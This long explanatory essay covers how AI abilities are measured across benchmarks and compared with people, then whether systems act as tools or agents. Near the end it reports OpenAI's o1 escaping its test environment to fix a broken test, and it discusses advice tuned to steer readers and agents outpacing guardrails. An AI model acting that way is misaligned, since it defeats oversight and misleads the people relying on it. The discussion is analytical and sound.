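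Krakauer also concludes that gains in one ability come partly at the expense of another, because seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative once he subtracts the general factor. The subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. Subtracting the first component from five equally correlated tests always leaves a correlation of −0.25 between every pair, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The subtraction explains some individual pairs less well. School arithmetic and graduate science correlate at −0.80, while competition mathematics and graduate science correlate at +0.59.

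Predictions depend heavily on why one component is so large. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves it gets a model that is better at everything, from a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark tables look about the same in both worlds, but only in a deep world is there reason to expect that a model that does well on ten tests will probably do well on an eleventh that nobody trained it for. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's heavy investment in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

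### Why the models' factor is not a scale for people

Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation mostly disappears.

Release date has a similar effect on AI models' scores. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. When he removed that trend, by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing what was left, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend does not fully account for it.

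Computing power and model size account for some of the rest. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was probably a stand-in for model size. The dominant factor disappeared in a statistical model that treated size separately. That model also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than an alternative built on principal components. People have no equivalent of model size that varies by a factor of a thousand, so a general factor among models may have a different cause from the one among people.

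Even a perfect general factor among models would not show where people fall. These scores are invented:

| Test-taker | Science questions | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 25 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 40 |
| Person | 25 | 95 |

The two columns correlate perfectly across the three models, and one component captures all the variance in the models' scores. Those scores give no reason to expect the person's scores. Model 3 scores 55 points higher than the person on science and 55 points lower on the puzzles. Its top rank on the models' shared factor only shows how it compares with the other models.

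The ADeLe Team, which develops another way of profiling models, points out that an ability shared by every model in a sample doesn't vary, so it cannot show up as a factor. Neither can an ability that every model lacks. If no model in the table could tie a shoelace, for example, the analysis would not reveal that this ability was missing. The method is therefore worst at finding the abilities that would matter most for the superset claim, those that people have and machines don't.

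### Adding people to the Epoch index

The obvious remedy is to include people in the table, as a September 2026 extension of the Epoch index does with nine tiers, from the average person to committees of experts. The single-scale version had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract picture puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse, so a single scale can't reproduce both patterns.

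The extension therefore estimates four abilities for every test-taker instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights on the four abilities, a difficulty and an allowance for lucky guesses. The four fitted abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzle-solving ("fluid intelligence"), scientific knowledge, long practical tasks on a computer ("agentic" work) and older question-and-answer tests.

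How models rank against people depends on the ability being compared. On scientific knowledge, the best models outperform every human tier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the best model scores 94.6%, experts in the relevant field score 81.2%, and skilled generalists score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. On agentic work, the best models had roughly matched skilled generalists by late summer 2026. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. If the recent trend on these puzzles continues, they will reach domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028.

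The four-axis version predicts scores held back from the fit much better than the single index, but its details are less certain. Only 6% of the table has data, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Repeated runs settled on the same axes only with extra assumptions. One of these, that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, builds dominance among people into the model. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human tiers differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. People also lead on the older tests, but this is uninformative because nobody has run the newest models on them.

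Giving people and models identical tests allows a cleaner but usually smaller comparison. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from clinical psychology. In one, the player opens boxes on a screen to find a hidden counter, which moves to a new box each time the player finds it. The score rewards finding every counter and penalises pointless moves, such as reopening a box that can't contain one. People averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had the full record, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same scene.

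The people struggled to remember information, while the models struggled to use information that was in front of them. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro struggled in the same conditions as people. For the other eight, the match with the human pattern was near zero or negative. The exact figures don't deserve much weight, because the test included only eleven people and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But two test-takers can get similar totals on this test while failing at different parts of it.

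### Tasks that people find easy and machines find hard

This pattern is called *uneven ability*, or *jaggedness*. The best-known early statement of it is *Moravec's paradox*. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this by evolution, much as Goldfeder and colleagues do for chess.

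The paradox is a good warning against guessing a machine's abilities from how hard people find a task, but it is less useful as a general law. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both. Those tasks get little attention, so the famous examples exaggerate how often what is hard for people is easy for machines, or the reverse.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes an experiment on how AI's uneven abilities affect people at work. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. They chose one set of tasks, which involved inventing and launching a new shoe, to suit the model. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work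 that graders rated more than 40% better.

Another task looked about as difficult but was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company, and the right answer depended on details in the interviews that changed the meaning of the figures. About 84% of those without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70% of those with it. On average, access to GPT-4 made a correct answer 19 percentage points less likely.

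GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the location of that boundary is out of date. The finding that skilled professionals couldn't tell which side a task was on has held up better. They had seen the model do well on some consulting work and used it for more, which would be sensible with a human colleague.

Benchmark designers have since looked for these gaps deliberately. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with the number people needed. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game. The best AI score was 0.50%, according to the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

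The gap then shrank quickly. The Foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported 62.7% on its standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it can remember. The same model scored 99.9% that day on another harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed. The Foundation uses 62.7% to compare the model with others, but someone who wants to know what the model can do when its makers set it up may care more about 99.9%. Changing the software around the model moved its score by 37 points, so a forecast has to specify both.

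### Whether the gaps close or move

There is a strong case that gaps between models and people close. In six months, models went from scoring almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 to getting most of the way on the standard harness. They have also reached or passed experts' scores on many older knowledge tests. Haznitrama and colleagues found that the best models matched or beat their human volunteers on the text versions of all three clinical tests.

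The gaps may also move. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 but 97.5% on the original 2019 version. An observer who knew only the older result would have expected the model to handle abstract puzzles in general. Haznitrama and colleagues found that the best models did worse when the same problems were presented as pictures. Krakauer found that his four older benchmarks behaved almost like a single dimension throughout, but when he added the graduate science test, the number of effective dimensions rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived.

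A selection effect complicates both cases. Designers of a new benchmark usually look for tasks that people can do and current models can't. A large gap between people and models at release therefore shows that such tasks still exist, but not how common they are in ordinary work. It would be informative to know how long designers have to search for these tasks and how long the gap lasts after publication. Models took more than six years to come close to a perfect score on the original series, but they closed most of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 in half a year. Two cases are weak evidence of a trend, and companies now have far more money to spend on closing whatever gap the public is watching.

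It would be unwise to plan around a particular weakness, such as an inability to handle games without instructions, and about as unwise to assume that a system has no weaknesses because the known ones are gone. Closing a gap on a public test shows that the model can do that test, but whether the skill carries over to similar tasks depends on whether the world is deep or contingent in Epoch AI's sense.

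### Ayumu and the numbers

People also make the superset assumption about animals. Almost everyone thinks humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, so people may assume that humans can do every mental task at least as well as chimpanzees can.

Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested this at Kyoto University in 2007 with a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. Five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares. The task was to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% right. At 210 milliseconds, too short to move the eyes around the screen, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed at about 80%.

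Ayumu had practised for a very long time and the students had not, but many people took the result as proof that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than humans. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people extended practice, and their accuracy at 210 milliseconds rose to Ayumu's level. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) also found that practice removed the chimpanzee's advantage.

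Whether human intelligence includes this ability depends on what counts as having it. Untrained adults do not match a trained chimpanzee, so predicting the students' performance in the experiment from their general intelligence would have failed. If being able to learn the ability with practice counts, humans probably do have it, though the evidence compares only a handful of volunteers with one exceptional animal. Even with equal accuracy, the trained people may have used a different method from Ayumu's.

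Chollet's distinction between skill and learning makes a machine's ability ambiguous in the same way. A model may fail a task today and pass it next month after its makers train it on a few thousand examples, so a forecaster has to specify whether the forecast is about the model's current skill or its ability to learn.

### Forecasting from a profile

If neither a single index nor a list of past scores is enough, a forecaster can try to work out which abilities a task requires and compare them with the system's. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a high jumper. Her 85% success rate is little use without the heights she attempted, but if we know she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three.

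The most developed version for language models is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and several fields of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more. A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers checked its ratings against people's, then tested 15 models on the questions. Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, explains in its summary, *ADeLe*, that a model's level on an ability is the demand at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

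To predict whether a system will answer an untested question correctly, someone scores the question's demands with the same guides and compares them with the system's ability levels. In a small example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with ability levels of (1, 2, 4, 2) is given a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system is predicted to fail because the question needs level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2. Its strength on the third ability doesn't help. The comparison also explains why the system is expected to fail, which an average score can't do.

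Some of the scales cover things that make a question harder or easier without requiring more ability. One is volume. If a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time, it will get all ten additions in an exercise right only about 60% of the time, although no single addition is harder. Another is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one during training. A separate measure covers how easy the answer is to guess.

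To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a statistical model on these demand levels and each system's record of right and wrong answers. They measured accuracy by the AUROC. If one question is picked at random from those the system got right and another from those it got wrong, the AUROC is the probability that the forecast gave the first a better chance of being answered correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

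The ADeLe Team reports that its forecaster scored 0.882 for GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.851 on unfamiliar tasks. Across all 15 models, scores on unfamiliar tasks ranged from 0.732 to 0.851. Zhou and colleagues found that these forecasts beat more opaque prediction methods, especially on new tasks. Microsoft's summary gives "approximately 88% accuracy". That appears to be the 0.882, in which case it is not the share of forecasts that were correct. The small drop from familiar to unfamiliar tasks is encouraging for anyone who wants to infer one ability from others. But the tasks are text questions with checkable answers, and the 15 models are all from 2025 or earlier. The ADeLe Team says newer systems need a new version.

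Profiles also help settle arguments about whether AI can "reason". Microsoft notes that one model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one. Both results are correct, because the tests differ in difficulty while the model's ability stays the same.

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues extended the approach to jobs. They profiled six Google and OpenAI systems using about 19,500 test questions. The systems' profiles had nearly the same shape. Knowledge, language and social understanding were the strongest abilities, and planning, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence (knowing that hidden objects still exist, which babies learn early) were the weakest. Moravec would have expected this pattern, although levels on different abilities are not strictly comparable, and the estimates for the three weakest are the hardest to separate from those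 for other abilities. Scores varied more between abilities than between systems, so switching to another company's model would affect performance less than switching to a different task.

The researchers also asked 410 employees what their work requires. Each picked five important activities and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities it needed most. A system's suitability for an activity is the weighted geometric mean of its ability levels. If two abilities are equally important, a system at levels 9 and 1 scores 3, and one at 4 and 4 scores 4. As with the harmonic mean that Imas and colleagues use, great strength in one ability only partly makes up for weakness in another.

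Nobody has yet shown that these scores predict success at real jobs. Prunty and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had chosen. It recovered the shape of the profiles with a correlation of 0.92 and ranked pairs of systems correctly by suitability 90% of the time. But the simulation generated its data using the same assumptions as the analysis, so a good result was likely even if real systems behave differently. The researchers describe the scores, which are not probabilities of success, as a way to choose which tasks to pilot.

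### Noticing when an inference has failed

Any forecast of this kind uses results on tested tasks to predict performance on an untested one, and sometimes it will be wrong. The forecaster can only find out by writing down a probability before running the test, because otherwise nearly any result will seem to fit the profile.

If the profile gives a system an 85% chance on each of 20 new questions, the expected number of successes is 17. If the questions are independent, 14 or fewer successes would happen by chance about one time in fifteen, so a score of 14 is a reason to run more questions. Nine or fewer would happen by chance less than once in ten thousand times. A score that low would mean the profile is wrong about this task, and so are any other forecasts that depend on the same step.

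The pattern of errors usually helps locate the problem. If a system fails questions that are well below its estimated level, the task probably has a demand that the profile leaves out. Changing one feature of the task at a time can reveal that demand. When Haznitrama and colleagues switched the same puzzles from multiple choice to free answers, GPT-5 improved from 54% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 38.5%. Someone using the multiple-choice scores to choose a model for open-ended work would have picked Claude Sonnet 4, which did worse on free answers.

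Unexpected success needs checking too, because a system that solves problems far above its estimated level may have learned something new or may have seen the answers in training. Rewriting the questions so that memorised answers no longer fit will usually show which happened. Repeating the identical test also matters, because some systems fail a task on one run and succeed on the next. On an easy picture version of the box game, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run could have greatly overstated or understated its ability.

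The consultants using GPT-4 had no such check. Testing the model on a few cases with known answers before relying on it could have shown them that the spreadsheet problem was different from the shoe task.

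## The forklift comparison, and deciding whether a system is a tool or an agent

A capability profile describes what a system can do, but not who decides what it does. A calculator's owner decides which sums it does, whereas a hired accountant does sums and decides which ones need doing. People who worry about superhuman AI often assume that a very capable machine will have purposes of its own, as the accountant does. The computer scientist Boaz Barak questioned this in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, a May 2023 blog post about language models such as OpenAI's GPT series.

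### Barak's argument

Barak starts from two beliefs he thinks many people share: more computing power (or a bigger brain) produces more intelligence, and more intelligence gives its owner more influence over the world. Developers use more computing power every year, so the two beliefs together make people uneasy. People also expect independence to grow with intelligence, because our ancestors became better able to choose their own goals as they evolved to be more intelligent.

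Barak points out that physical strength works differently. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can lift a 300 kg yoke and walk 24 metres with it in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker than she is, but stronger when driving a forklift. If strength means what someone can get done, it belongs to the driver and the forklift together. People can also combine the strength of several machines for one big job or divide it among small ones.

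He thinks a GPT model could supply intelligence in the same way. Developers use most of the computation for pretraining, in which the model learns to continue a piece of text, and people can pose a surprising number of problems as text to continue. A model that could read a year's physics papers and write the next one well would have to be good at physics. So a text predictor could keep getting more intelligent and be a general problem-solver without having goals.

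Barak says that the forklift's driver may itself be an AI, which someone could make from a GPT model by further training or just by writing a suitable prompt. But if an agent gets most of its intelligence from a predictor that many other agents can also use, he expects many powerful agents with competing goals rather than one that dominates. He adds that such a world "might not be safer, but it is different".

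That conclusion assumes that many agents have access to the predictor, which the analogy doesn't establish. If one company had a far better predictor than anyone else and kept it private, a single dominant agent would still be possible, even if all its intelligence came from prediction.

### What separates a tool from an agent

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a definition in the early 2010s that people still use. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen quotes it at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that argues against relying on tools. Karnofsky describes both kinds of system as two-step procedures:

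1. Work out which action would score best on some measure, given the available data.
2. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives. An agent carries the action out.

Karnofsky's main example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the route. Since the program isn't trying to get the driver to take any particular route, he sees no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

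By this definition, the same program can be a tool or an agent, depending on how it is run. Karnofsky lists the chess engine Rybka among his tools. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, uses another chess engine, Stockfish, as its example of goal-oriented behaviour. When Stockfish plays a game, it keeps playing for a win whatever its opponent does, and changes its plans when something blocks them. When a player uses it to analyse a position, it lists moves with scores and the player picks one. The calculation is much the same in both cases, so MIRI and Karnofsky are both right about chess engines.

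### Where a language model differs from a forklift

A forklift driver chooses the load, the route and the shelf. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter has about as much control. Someone who asks an AI system to "increase our sales this quarter" chooses only the goal, and the system must choose how to reach it. The system's manufacturer may also influence the result, whereas forklift makers have no comparable way to influence what a warehouse stores. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, warn that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company, even when those choices conflict with the users' values.

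Users are also less able to check an AI's work than a forklift's. Erler and Müller note that a calculator gives the right answer without making its user any better at mathematics. The forklift doesn't strengthen Barak's arms either, but he can see whether the crate has reached the shelf. A person who couldn't have written the physics paper may be unable to tell whether it is right, so owning the tool may not put them in charge of the result.

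A forklift's lifting power is separate from the decisions about where it goes. To make it work by itself, engineers have to add something that can plan. A text predictor already has much of this ability, because it learned from text by people who make plans and describe carrying them out. Gwern considered the danger mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text. A short program can turn such a model into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for the next action, running that action on a computer and adding the result to the text. This changes Karnofsky's second step from "show" to "do" without changing the model.

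Forklifts also have no model of their drivers. A language model has to track what writers know and want in order to predict what they will write, so it can estimate how a reader will react. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* shows the danger with a medical system that picks its report by predicting what will happen after the patient reads it, and counts the case as a success if the disease disappears. A false and horrifying prognosis that drives the patient to suicide would then count as a cure. The discussion suggests that a tool-like design finds the best answer separately from deciding how to present it, so it never uses the presentation to make the answer come true. Training on people's ratings of replies weakens this separation, because a reply can earn a high rating by being correct or by being pleasant to read.

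The forklift comparison works well for a model that answers narrow questions the user can check. It becomes less accurate as instructions get vaguer, answers get harder to check, and more of the output is acted on directly.

### Bulldozers, aeroplanes and the human level

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, uses similar machines to make a different point. It argues that machines could become much better than us at solving problems in general, just as bulldozers are much stronger than people and aeroplanes much faster. Like the blog post that replied to Kelly, it reasons that evolution is unlikely to have made human brains the best possible design.

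MIRI reaches the same conclusion from examples in computing. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and became better than any human player in three days, without studying human games.

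These comparisons are good evidence that human level is not a natural limit, but they aren't evidence about goals. AISafety.info's list of advantages includes an AI's ability to work towards its goals around the clock, but a bulldozer has no goals, so that item needs a separate argument. Barak's forklift comparison is about who directs the capability and doesn't depend on how far it can grow. Someone can accept both comparisons and expect tools far more intelligent than any person.

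### Why tools might become agents

Gwern doubts that people would go on using advanced AI systems as tools, partly for economic reasons. He argues that customers want to be at their destination, not to have good directions. Keeping a person in the process also holds the work back more as machines improve. Suppose a job takes an hour, including six minutes for a person to approve the result. If the machine's part becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes about six and a half minutes, and nearly all of that is the approval. The only way to speed it up much further is to shorten or drop the approval.

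The human approver may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007, the human partner's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. He accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

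He also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next can learn more from the same resources. He offers a short proof that "Agent AIs are supersets of Tool AIs". An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool and will beat it whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is useless.

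It is reasonable to think that an idealised agent would have all of an adviser's abilities, but it will act as a mere adviser only when that serves its goals. A customer who wants an adviser could therefore buy a system with those abilities and find that it doesn't act as one.

The post *Tools want to become agents* describes another route from tool to agent. Someone might ask a tool AI for the best plan that uses only their own money, energy and influence. The AI is also one of their resources, perhaps the most effective one, so the best plan may be to have it act directly. The AI would then be recommending that they turn it into an agent, even though it had only given advice.

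Barak replied that he agrees with much of this. He expects people to build useful agents and doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. His point is about which kind of training produces intelligence. A model can take trillions of small learning steps on text that already exists, but not if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. So he describes a share-trading agent built on GPT-4 as a forklift that accounts for 99.9% of the computation, plus a thin layer of adaptation. Gwern partly agrees. He calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

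Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, raised a different objection in the comments. He agreed that intelligence, the ability to understand and predict the world, is not the same as agency, the ability to pursue goals through long sequences of actions. But he argued that the main methods of producing one also tend to produce the other. A network that learns to do many difficult tasks becomes good at pursuing goals, which requires a decent understanding of the world. He thought that training a network to predict mostly produces intelligence alone, at least at realistic amounts of training, but that people can very easily turn the resulting system into an agent and have commercial reasons to do so.

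This objection gives us reason to think companies are less likely to produce a system that is very intelligent and pursues nothing, though such a system may still be possible. The objection is stronger the more companies train their systems on tasks instead of text.

### How much computation goes into reinforcement learning

Barak gave no source for the 99.9%, but it was a reasonable guess for GPT-3.5, the example he used. Figures published since then vary widely.

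| Model | What the developer reported | Share of training computation after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (Barak's estimate, 2023) | None | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero (January 2025) | Reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much chip time as pretraining | About 4% |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | Training after pretraining used more computation than pretraining | Over 50% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 (later in 2026) | "Additional training" and reinforcement learning took 85% | 85%, possibly including more pretraining |

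DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company, and Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it applied 20 times more reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model than before. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Composer 2 used the same base and was further pretrained on code, so some of the 85% may not be training on tasks.

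Large developers have been moving the same way. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. That doesn't tell us what share of Grok 4's training compute went to reinforcement learning. A slide at the launch seemed to show as much computing power going to reinforcement learning as to pretraining, but it was ambiguous.

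Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on the unit. It uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model has to write out long attempts one piece at a time. Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5 to 20%. At the midpoints, chips do about twice as much arithmetic per hour in pretraining. A developer that splits its chip time equally would therefore report that reinforcement learning made up 50% of training by time or cost, but only about 33% by arithmetic.

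So 99.9% is no longer a safe assumption. A company that adapts someone else's model naturally spends a larger share on adaptation, so Cursor's figures don't show that most leading models are past the halfway mark.

It is unclear whether the share will keep rising. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that matching the gain from giving a model 100 times more computation when answering typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Developers could manage such increases only because they had started from a very low base, so he expects further increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI replied that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since the models Ord studied. It also pointed out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before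 with any amount of computation when answering.

### What is left of the argument

Barak's forecast of many competing agents is weaker if a large share of computation comes after pretraining. Suppose two companies build agents on the same public predictor, which took 99.9 units of computation, and one uses 0.1 units for adaptation while the other uses 1. Their totals are 100 and 100.9, so the shared predictor keeps them almost level. If the predictor took 15 units and the companies use 85 and 850 for adaptation, their totals are 100 and 865. Ability doesn't grow in proportion to computation, but the second company has a large advantage that it doesn't have to share. For example, Cursor could build Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's model because that model was open, but Cursor kept its own additions private.

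Shares of computation don't show where a model's intelligence comes from, though. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this using chess, where they could control every stage of training. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, trained them to write out possible lines of play before moving, then rewarded them for solving puzzles, but only if every move in the solution was right.

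Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning also solved more puzzles after it, and longer pretraining made each extra round of reinforcement learning more effective. As the total training budget grew, the best share of it to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already tended to make. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to make correct moves it had almost never made before, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

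These results suggest that reinforcement learning is more than a thin adapter, but it doesn't replace the predictor. Barak was right that the predictor matters a great deal even when it takes a smaller share of the budget, but he underestimated what the later training can add. The models were tiny, so we can't use the 32% figure to choose the split for a large one. However, Shen and colleagues found the same dependence on pretraining in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. A language model that started from random settings would almost never produce anything worth rewarding.

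Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce an agent either. A model rewarded for answering single mathematics questions learns to reason, but it doesn't practice pursuing a goal through a long series of actions. Training a model for agentic coding, the product Cursor sells, does give it that practice.

Companies intend to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who predicted in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft, Google and xAI also advertised agents in 2025. The page also cites METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete on its own. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 on tasks that take 214 minutes, although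 a later correction lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the longest its tests can measure reliably. These figures measure what models can do as agents, but not how much everyday AI use is agentic.

### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to build AI systems that are intelligent but not agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called *Scientist AI* that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would form theories from data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty, so the system would give several possible explanations with probabilities.

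Researchers could use Scientist AI to speed up science, including research on AI safety. It could also be a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and the software blocks the action if the probability is too high. The guardrail doesn't need a goal of its own because it only has to estimate a probability for each proposed action.

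Gwern's argument about learning is a serious problem for this plan. If systems that choose their own data and experiments learn faster, the agents may come to understand the world better than the guardrail that checks them. The guardrail could then approve a harmful plan because it can't predict the plan's consequences. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, so the guardrail may not need to match the agent in everything, but nobody knows how far behind it could be and still work.

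### Signs that a system is nearer a tool or an agent

Someone who has to judge a particular system can look at how it behaves and how its makers trained it.

| What to check | Nearer a tool | Nearer an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user has to specify | Each step | Only the result |
| What happens after an answer | The system waits | It takes further steps until the job is done |
| What happens when its usual method fails | It reports the failure | It finds another way |
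| Whether it can work without carrying out actions itself | Yes, with little loss | No, most of the job depends on acting |
| Whether its advice depends on how the reader will react | Only the wording changes | The recommendation changes |
| What its makers rewarded in training | Predicting text or answering single questions | Results of long tasks |

A tester can check how a system handles failure by giving it an ordinary job and removing something it needs, such as access to a file. The *Aren't AIs just tools?* page describes how OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. Customers pay for persistence, and it isn't bad in itself, but it shows that the system treats the result as the goal and the method as replaceable.

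A tester can check whether a system's advice depends on how the reader will respond by describing the same patient twice. In one version the doctor follows all advice, and in the other the doctor always prescribes half of any recommended dose. A tool should recommend the same dose both times, perhaps with a warning in the second. A system that doubles the dose in the second version without saying so is choosing its answer to influence what the doctor prescribes. This isn't a sign of bad intentions, since a well-meaning human colleague might do the same, but the doctor can no longer assume that the recommended dose is the one the patient should get.

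The signs will often conflict, because many systems fall between tool and agent. The signs also apply to the whole arrangement of model, software and permissions. If a hospital finds that a model is closer to a tool when doctors type questions into a chat window, it needs to check again before connecting the same model to the prescription system.

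## Inferring motives from how a system was made

A hospital that finds its system acts like an agent still doesn't know what the system will try to achieve. It can make an informed guess by looking at the process that produced the system. For example, evolution can explain why humans fear death. Our ancestors who ran from predators and kept back from cliffs left more descendants than those who didn't, and we inherited their caution.

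### The evolutionary argument

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that intelligence alone does not create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. They think people expect a clever machine to seek power because cleverness helped our primate ancestors win social rank, and rank helped them have offspring. AI systems never went through natural selection, so "they did not need to evolve a survival instinct". The psychologist Steven Pinker has made much the same case.

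Zador and LeCun support the point about domination with other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. This is decent evidence that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance. It isn't evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to survive, because a cooperative elephant still runs from a fire. Every intelligent animal has evolved, so examples of intelligence without an evolved wish to live have to come from machines. The chess engine Stockfish, for instance, plays better than any person and does nothing to stop its user from closing the window.

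The argument rules out a survival drive that arises from intelligence alone, but not one that comes from somewhere else, such as the system's training. It also doesn't show that people will succeed in giving machines the goals they intend. Zador and LeCun assume this when they write that even in the worst case the robots will remain under our command.

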